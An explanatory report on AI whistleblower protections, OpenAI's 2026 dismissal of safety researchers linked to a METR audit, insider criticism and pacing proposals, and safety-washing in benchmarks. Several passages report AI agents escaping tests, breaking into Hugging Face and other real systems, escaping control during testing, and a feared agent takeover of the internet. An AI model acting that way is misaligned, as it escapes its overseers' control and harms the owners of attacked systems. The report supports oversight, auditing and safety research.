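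The federal bill would drop the requirement that a danger be catastrophic. Its standard of "substantial and specific" danger has applied to government employees for decades, and courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe to be under way before an employee may speak. Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill the strongest proposal so far. Employees would need only a reasonable belief in the danger, and companies could not force disputes into private arbitration.

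Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by the autumn of 2026. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical version, which also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups including ARI (2026) wrote to Senate leaders that whistleblower protections deserved Congress's attention, but did not include them among its minimum demands. Two weeks later Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled.

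The EU rules cover far more people and are the only ones of the three that can protect someone who goes to the public. The person must usually have reported to an authority first and received no adequate response in time. They can go public straight away if the public interest is in imminent danger, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. If an employer then punishes them, it must prove that it had other grounds.

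A report under these rules has to concern a breach of the AI Act. Ignoring a serious risk can be a breach, because the Act requires companies with the most capable general models to assess and reduce such risks. The greater limitation is that, although a researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the EU's AI Office, European employment protections would probably do little to stop a Californian employer from dismissing them.

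### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

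OpenAI had asked METR to independently audit the break-in. Redwood Research, the non-profit where Buck Shlegeris works, also took part. An outside auditor needs to know what the models did, which records exist and how the company's monitoring was supposed to work. Published material does not cover this, so someone inside the company has to answer the auditor's questions. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

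METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter to OpenAI citing new reporting and research that suggested the company might have limited the audit and that the agents' operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. Korbak's position would have been awkward even if everyone meant well, because he would have needed to tell METR enough to keep the audit from reaching the wrong conclusion without breaking his employer's rules.

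The three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, to The Information, which had reported on the subject on 1 September. They also denied any wrongdoing in their contacts with METR. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models closely and to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. They feared the company might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what auditors could see, and wrote that the abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

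Each also gave a separate account on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished doing so. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. The letter said Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

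OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals followed a "breach of trust" and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

Later in the month, reports emerged that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking details of model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

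### What the evidence supports

OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, the rule each person broke or any example of what they shared. The researchers have not produced a written reason for their dismissal or a record of the Signal conversations. Those messages could best settle the matter, but they may have disappeared.

OpenAI's best argument is that permission to speak to an auditor doesn't cover every kind of information or every channel. A company has to know what information its staff share outside it, and disappearing messages prevent it from checking. Many people use them for ordinary privacy, but a researcher who handles secrets about a frontier model should probably expect questions. OpenAI also had good reason to worry about leaks that autumn, when the authorities arrested one of its engineers in an unrelated case and accused him of bugging an executive meeting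 room. He pleaded not guilty. A company may also keep quiet about dismissals to protect the privacy of those involved or to avoid a lawsuit.

Some of the evidence favours the researchers. The explanations for their dismissals are not very consistent. Korbak heard that the reason was his contact with METR, which OpenAI would not confirm, while the allegation against Wang concerned an email account. The dismissals also came about a month after Korbak helped METR carry out an audit that others said OpenAI had restricted. All three researchers had spoken publicly about AI risk in September. However, Tech Times UK noted that none of the reporting it had reviewed linked those posts to the dismissals, and OpenAI kept all three employed for weeks after the posts of 10 and 11 September.

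The two accounts may overlap. OpenAI could have objected to Korbak's use of a private channel, while he regarded every message as part of the audit. Redwood's role makes this plausible, but it is not publicly known whether the chats with Greenblatt were related to the audit. On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and set a deadline of 13 November for answers.

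There is therefore too little evidence to conclude that OpenAI retaliated, or that the researchers leaked secrets. The warning in their letter about other staff is easier to assess, because an employee who cannot tell which conduct led to a dismissal has to avoid anything that might have, including frank conversations with auditors. OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing personal details by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators, and through which channels.

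### The earlier case of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute two and a half years earlier. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* first reported the dismissals.

Aschenbrenner gave his account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. He said he had written a memo about OpenAI's poor security, and that sharing it with some board members after a serious incident had angered the company's leaders. He had also refused to sign the staff letter of November 2023 that demanded the board's resignation after it fired Altman. He described the leak as a brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he considered sensitive.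 He said this was normal practice at the company. OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, which he thought was no secret.

Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, wrote that this account was troubling if true and complete, but stressed that it was only one side. More than a week after the podcast, OpenAI had not responded. It later told the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure.

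In both cases, OpenAI accused safety researchers of sharing sensitive material, and the researchers replied that they had removed the sensitive parts. OpenAI said it had not acted because of their safety or security concerns. Outsiders have never been able to compare the material with the rules that applied to it. A researcher who wants useful comments on a safety plan has to share some detail, and OpenAI seems to have had no limit on sharing that both sides understood in advance.

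Aschenbrenner's case also differs because he chose his outside readers himself, whereas OpenAI had assigned Korbak to deal with METR. Aschenbrenner at least knew which document the company objected to. In 2024, OpenAI had little reason to expect outside researchers to see its internal safety work, but by 2026 it had publicly committed to embedding auditors.

### Would the law cover the three researchers?

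Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees under SB 53, since investigating the Hugging Face break-in looks very much like assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. Wang's position is less clear because it depends on what she managed. Whom they told is a harder problem, because SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to METR, Redwood or the readers of X. So if OpenAI dismissed Korbak because of what he told METR, SB 53 would probably not help him, even if everything he said was true and important.

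They would have a better case if they had also raised qualifying concerns with managers and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Their public statements are mostly about METR, monitoring and the company's culture, and do not set out such a claim. The older California law would require them to have reported a suspected breach of law, and they have not publicly described doing so.

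The federal bill would have the same gap if Congress passed it unchanged, because it does not list private evaluators as protected recipients. Its wider definition of danger would help someone who took concerns about OpenAI's monitoring to a federal agency or to Congress. The EU's rules could protect a public disclosure, but only if it met their conditions, and probably not for staff employed in California.

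Telling the state attorney general would have been much safer. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, after admitting that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations. But SB 53 would protect a covered employee who told the Attorney General about those incidents, if they reasonably believed the information revealed a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

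Legislators could close the gap by adding approved outside evaluators to the list of people staff may tell. They would need to decide who approves evaluators and what evaluators may do with the trade secrets they receive. Companies would reasonably want evaluators to have good security. A researcher in Korbak's position could then answer an auditor's questions without relying on the employer to agree later that answering them was part of the job.

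## Does public criticism by insiders change what companies and governments do?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in seven posts on X, which are probably the most widely read criticism of a frontier lab by one of its own staff. Coxon, who was 27, worked on making models more capable and was not on a safety team. He specialised in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. He had done this work for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, including only four months at Anthropic, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

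Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that improves itself. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers who sounded calm in the press admitted their fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but believed they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a gamble that no one should launch "from a private company's Slack". He hoped for pacing agreements between American labs, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

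The researcher complained that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not claim that the work was fake.

Some of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, a leader of Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another current employee, wrote that human extinction could happen in the next few years.

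Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Five days later, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put them at 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. Views overstate the number of readers, because X can count one person several times. Seniority and detail don't explain the difference, since Leike had led a team and had a specific grievance about its compute, while Coxon was a much less senior researcher making general claims.

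Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned, and was about to join METR. He had planned to explain his decision later, but Coxon's posts made him want to say more straight away. On 11 September he wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face partly through luck. He also thought that just holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win, but doubted that the political will for it would appear while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening inside them.

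### What legislators did

Politicians reacted within a day. On 9 September Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. By 11 September dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had asked for urgent action. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, with statements from lawmakers who rarely play a major part in AI debates.

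This surge of attention is the effect that can most confidently be traced to Coxon, because the lawmakers were responding directly to him and Hubinger. Sanders based his argument on the fact that the people making the technology admitted the danger.

It is much harder to credit him with the legislation. Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later in September. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The resignation probably gave the bill a better audience, but Sanders had already been calling for AI safeguards. Senator Ted Cruz responded to the week's warnings by mentioning a bill on catastrophic risks that he was writing with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in late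 July, well before the resignation, that he had been working on that bill "for quite a while". Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems.

Congress also had little time to act on the attention. Solender noted that the House had only four more days in session before the November election, and that its Republican leaders planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats spoke of AI as an issue to take up in 2027. Sanders and Casar's bill has not become law. By November, Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

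New York's city council moved faster, and its speaker, Julie Menin, asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) listed the proposals before the council. One would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties that authorities recover from AI companies, another would let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances, and a third would require outside validation of some systems before anyone could deploy them in the city.

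Coxon's fame helps explain his invitation to the council hearing. A critic can draw attention to a hearing, but it took legal power to get the companies to take part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives only after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, and the council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit when it did not respond.

### Amodei's call for pacing

On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that argued for slowing down and proposed three steps. First, every frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments would try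 to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators such access too. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also responded favourably.

In the essay, Amodei named two things that had convinced him, and despite the timing, Coxon's resignation was not one of them. He did say "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as paddo reported. The first reason he gave in the essay was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly misaligned as OpenAI's, could take over the entire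 internet.

Chief executives have reasons not to say that a departing employee forced them to act, so Amodei's explanation isn't conclusive, but other evidence supports it. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which Altman called pacing "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks". OpenAI had published its own account of pacing in August, after pausing some training. Even Coxon wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs more viable.

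Amodei's essay also took its title from a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which he linked to when he introduced his plan. More than 1,100 people who still worked at frontier labs had signed it in late July, soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

The most plausible account is that the summer's incidents and the speed of AI research had already moved the companies towards pacing, and that Coxon's resignation affected when Amodei spoke and how many people listened. Without it, a similar essay would probably have appeared within weeks or months.

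Amodei also agreed with Coxon more about the problem than about the solution. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be needed. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in November he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. One of his reasons, that authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, was close to the reasoning Coxon had resigned over.

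### The White House commitments

On 29 September companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

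The accord came three weeks after Coxon's posts, but little else connects them. His thread did not ask for auditors or safety teams. On 12 September, Amodei and Altman had offered to admit outside evaluators, which is much closer to the auditing commitment. Officials also did not need a resignation to learn that AI agents had broken into real systems. Coxon may have made it more embarrassing for a company to refuse, but there is no public evidence of this.

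Benton's demands match later events better. The table compares what he asked for on 11 September with the position in early December.

| Benton's demand | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| More disclosure about the pace of AI progress inside companies | Anthropic published three measures on 17 September. METR assessed the speed of its research in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
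| Stricter reporting of incidents and near-misses | Amodei has proposed a legal duty to disclose serious incidents, but there is no federal law |
| Safety frameworks that meet minimum standards | Minimum standards for internal controls are due in January, under a voluntary accord |
| Independent checks on whether companies meet the standards | Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and six companies have agreed to hire auditors |

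Benton did not invent these ideas, and much of the progress is voluntary or unfinished. But a company or an official could start work on each idea immediately, and METR already had people who knew how to assess a lab. An official would find it much harder to act on the message that the labs are gambling with everyone's lives.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's most concrete steps came almost three months after the resignation. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that no safety or security incident caused the delay, in a paragraph quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining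 Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026). It has moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report cited in AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026). By one outside estimate, Anthropic had only 40 full-time technical safety researchers in 2025, so this is a large transfer, even though the 100 include people working on security.

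Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half of Anthropic's lead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thought his model slightly understated the effect. Research on better training methods would continue during the delay.

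Lifland expects more from the waiting period. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The delays add up because the wait applies to each new model. Amodei suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland welcomed the waiting periods but wanted a much longer slowdown, with an international agreement.

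It is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic did because of its critics. By late November, the critics included METR, which had said that Anthropic's August risk report understated how fast its research was accelerating, and the signatories of a public statement that called Anthropic unsafe. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It might have delayed the model without any of this pressure, because it had the same worries about security and alignment. Outsiders also don't know how firm the November date was, though an embedded evaluator could find out.

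A clearer example of changed conduct came in the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their models had escaped from tests and reached real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. The incidents were enough to prompt these changes, weeks before Coxon resigned.

### Criticism from people who stayed

The July statement is the largest example of staff speaking out without resigning. It had 1,134 signatures when *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported it, and gained more afterwards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, signed it. The signatories warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support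 an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI deliberately.

Employers could easily support this request because it was addressed to the government and did not ask any lab to slow down first. That partly explains why so many senior people could sign, but it also limited what the statement could achieve directly. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This was a small part of what the signatories wanted, and there is no evidence that the statement led to it. The statement's clearer achievement was to make slowing down a respectable position inside the labs. Amodei and Altman would have found it harder to dismiss pacing as the view of outsiders after their own senior scientists had signed.

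A current employee who speaks out alone has less protection and usually less effect. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected on X to subpoenas that OpenAI had sent, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, to non-profit groups critical of the company. He wrote that this "doesn't seem great", and that he might be risking his career by saying so. OpenAI defended the subpoenas. Achiam kept his job, but his post is not known to have changed how OpenAI treated its critics.

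Several resignations also made the news but had little known effect. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI and was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was in peril. Neither is known to have changed a law or a company's policy, and the same is true of the OpenAI researcher who criticised its advertising plans in the New York Times that month.

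Adler and Coxon had similar messages, so timing probably explains much of the difference in response. By September 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked a real company, METR had published an investigation, and the statement by lab employees had made pacing familiar, so Coxon's audience could connect his warning to recent events. It also helped that Hubinger and Marks immediately agreed with him, because Anthropic could not easily present him as an isolated or disgruntled junior employee.

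Specific evidence seems to matter more in getting a company to change a particular practice. The best example is still OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, where journalists had the documents and the company could easily fix the problem. Leike's complaint about compute achieved much less. He gave no figures, and OpenAI would have had to take chips from other teams to satisfy him.

Some influence also happens in private, without anyone resigning or posting anything. Amodei describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. This is weak evidence, since he is describing his own company's strategy and gives no figures, but the mechanism is believable because companies compete hard for these people.

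### Can anyone check the warnings?

Outsiders could verify very little in Coxon's thread, which named no document, meeting or decision at Anthropic. One senior House Democrat told Solender "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

Coxon mainly claimed that people inside the labs believe AI could kill everyone. A reasonable reply to the complaint about documents is that the best evidence of what people believe is what they say under their own names. Hubinger and Marks supplied that evidence within a day. Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, added that Hubinger meant what he said and had worked on the problem for almost a decade, starting long before language models were lucrative. Coxon was probably also bound by confidentiality, like most people who resign.

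But this only shows what they believe. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal judgement, and outsiders cannot check how he arrived at it. It mainly gives legislators a reason to ask for better evidence. Benton's proposals for reporting and independent assessment follow from that need, and would be worth adopting even if the true risk were much lower than Hubinger thinks.

### Do the warnings work as advertising?

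Trent wrote that Anthropic already had a marketing department, "called 'existential risk'". On this view, each warning makes investors and customers more interested in the product, because a product that frightens its own makers must be extraordinarily powerful. Others saw a commercial motive in the call for pacing. Albergotti (2026) observed in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that a multibillion-dollar race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objected to letting AI companies police themselves. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. If every lab slowed down now, Anthropic might keep its lead.

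These are good arguments against letting Anthropic set the rules, but weaker ones against Coxon. He denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt, left the industry and gave up his equity, although after four months he had probably earned only a small part of it. He also accused Anthropic by name of irresponsibility and raised the possibility of a ban that would hurt its business.

A sincere warning can still help sell the product, even if the speaker does not want it to. The more useful test is whether the company then makes sacrifices that advertising would not require. Anthropic's delay partly passes this test, because it gave rivals time to catch up. The essay of 12 September, taken alone, hardly passes it. Its only firm commitment was to admit evaluators, and the steps that required sacrifice depended on governments or other companies.

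### The cost inside the company

The remaining objection, which Achiam raised in 2024, is that product teams will shut out safety researchers who might go public. Coxon gave colleagues some reason for this caution when he wrote about fears that executives and senior researchers had expressed privately. He named nobody, but an executive who read the thread might be less candid at the next meeting.

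He was not a safety researcher, so his posts may have done less damage to the safety teams' reputation for discretion than if a team member had written them. Anthropic's chief executive also agreed with much of what he said, and the company is not known to have punished Hubinger or Marks for agreeing with him. But other employees can conclude from this only that criticism was safe when the chief executive mostly shared it. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers a few weeks later gives employees a reason to be more careful, whatever the real grounds were.

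Benton's move to METR is one way to avoid this conflict. He can still examine the labs, and his new job doesn't require him to keep a product team's trust. But he will depend on the companies to give METR access and show it the evidence that matters.

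## What is safety-washing, and how can it be told from real safety work?

A company is "greenwashing" when it makes itself or its products look better for the environment than they are. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, gave the example of Chevron, an oil company with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. By one hostile account, Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl suggested calling the same behaviour in AI "safetywashing" and expected it to become more common as alignment attracted more money and attention. The term is probably older, since one reader remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018.

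Scholl's AI example was a new company that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As he understood the argument, the work would help with alignment because it involved collecting feedback about what people want. He guessed that the project would make AI less safe, but said he might be missing something.

Greenwashing is easier to identify with confidence than safety-washing, because outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions. A reader of the forum post *Beware safety washing* objected that nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is very hard to say objectively that a company is "doing it wrong". That is a good reply to people who call any research they disagree with safety-washing, but it doesn't excuse a company that has broken a specific promise.

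People use "safety-washing" to mean three different things. Some mean research that is labelled as safety work but mainly makes models more capable. Some mean safety promises that a company doesn't keep, which is the charge against OpenAI over its 20% compute pledge. Others mean a company having a better reputation for safety than its conduct deserves. A company can do one of these without doing the others. OpenAI's Superalignment team did real research on supervising stronger models while the company was refusing its requests for chips. Anthropic could publish excellent safety research and still have a better reputation than it deserves, if it races as hard as its rivals do.

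These charges also need different evidence. A company's records can show whether it kept a promise, and its release decisions can show whether it deserves its image. Showing that research is mislabelled requires measuring its effect on models. Research can be mislabelled without anyone lying, because a researcher can believe that a method makes models safer when it mostly makes them more capable.

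### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

The best-known study of mislabelled research, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), examines benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. AI companies often report safety benchmark scores as signs of progress when they release a model (*Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, 2026). If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, a company can train a bigger model and announce that it is safer without having done any safety research.

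Ren and colleagues first gave each model a single capability score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense puzzles. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. They then used principal component analysis, a standard way to find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. Each model's weighted sum is its capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

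Next, they ran the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer. For each benchmark they calculated a Spearman correlation, which compares the models' safety ranking with their capability ranking. It is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if they are reversed, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure looks much like another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low.

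| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
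| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power and doing harm in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

*Safetywashing* concluded that around half of safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability and training compute. The benchmarks it criticised included ETHICS, whose first author, Dan Hendrycks, also co-wrote *Safetywashing*.

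The choice of scoring rule can decide which group a benchmark falls into. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right, always with 60% confidence, while another gets 90% right, always with 100% confidence. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident, but the second has the better Brier score, 0.10 compared with 0.24. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy among language models, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

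They considered benchmarks like WMDP unlikely to be used for safety-washing, because more capable models get worse scores. That is true, but WMDP's correlation with capability (−0.88) is about as strong as QuALITY's. A small model that knows no biology looks very safe on WMDP. The benchmark is more useful for checking whether a method has removed dangerous knowledge from a particular model.

A correlation across models also doesn't prove that capability caused the better scores, because the companies with the most compute may also do the most safety training. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis on 27 base models, which haven't had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. TruthfulQA's correlation with capability fell from 0.81 to 0.70, which is still high.

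One of their examples of misuse involves BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Some of its questions are ambiguous, to test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. Others have a clear answer and serve only as a comparison. Scores on the clear questions had a 0.77 correlation with capability. Google DeepMind reported these scores as a safety measure for its Gemma models, although BBQ's creators had explained what the clear questions were for.

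Ren and colleagues describe three processes that produce safety-washing. People tend to accept work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher did it. Companies try to look responsible by reporting safety scores that rise with capability, especially when the public or regulators are watching. Researchers also describe capability work as safety work to win grants. These processes are plausible, but the study measured benchmarks rather than motives, so it can't show how common each one is.

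### What a correlation can show

To interpret these figures, suppose five models take two safety tests, X and Y. Rank 1 is the best in every column.

| Model | Capability | Safety on test X | Safety on test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 2 |

To find the correlation, we first square the difference between each model's two ranks and add up the squares. With five models, the correlation is 1 − (6 × sum) / 120. The sum is 2 for test X and 26 for test Y, so the correlations are 0.9 and −0.3.

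A company could probably do better on test X just by making its model more capable, so a higher score on X is weak evidence of safety research. But X could still be a good test, because safety might really improve with capability, and a researcher who keeps the model the same and changes only the training method can learn something from the score.

Capability clearly doesn't settle the order of these five models on test Y, but that doesn't mean Y measures safety. Randomly assigned safety ranks would produce a correlation of at least 0.3 in one direction or the other about 68% of the time, and a positive correlation of 0.9 or higher one time in 24.

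Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, encountered this problem with real models. One of their benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can recognise unsafe actions in records of an AI agent's behaviour. Across the first nine models they tested, the ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge, but across 20 models the correlation was 0.16. Ren and colleagues' 26 models are a much firmer basis than nine, but some of their mid-range correlations could easily change with a different selection of models.

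### What newer tests found

The models in the 2024 study are now very old, so its figures are mostly of historical interest. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest newer test. It covered 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which proved usable for comparing the models. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, but this pattern was distinct from capability. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

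Desai and colleagues also looked at BBQ, a bias benchmark. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" might be biased, or it might just reason badly. They found that BBQ accuracy was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result companies report with a new commercial model.

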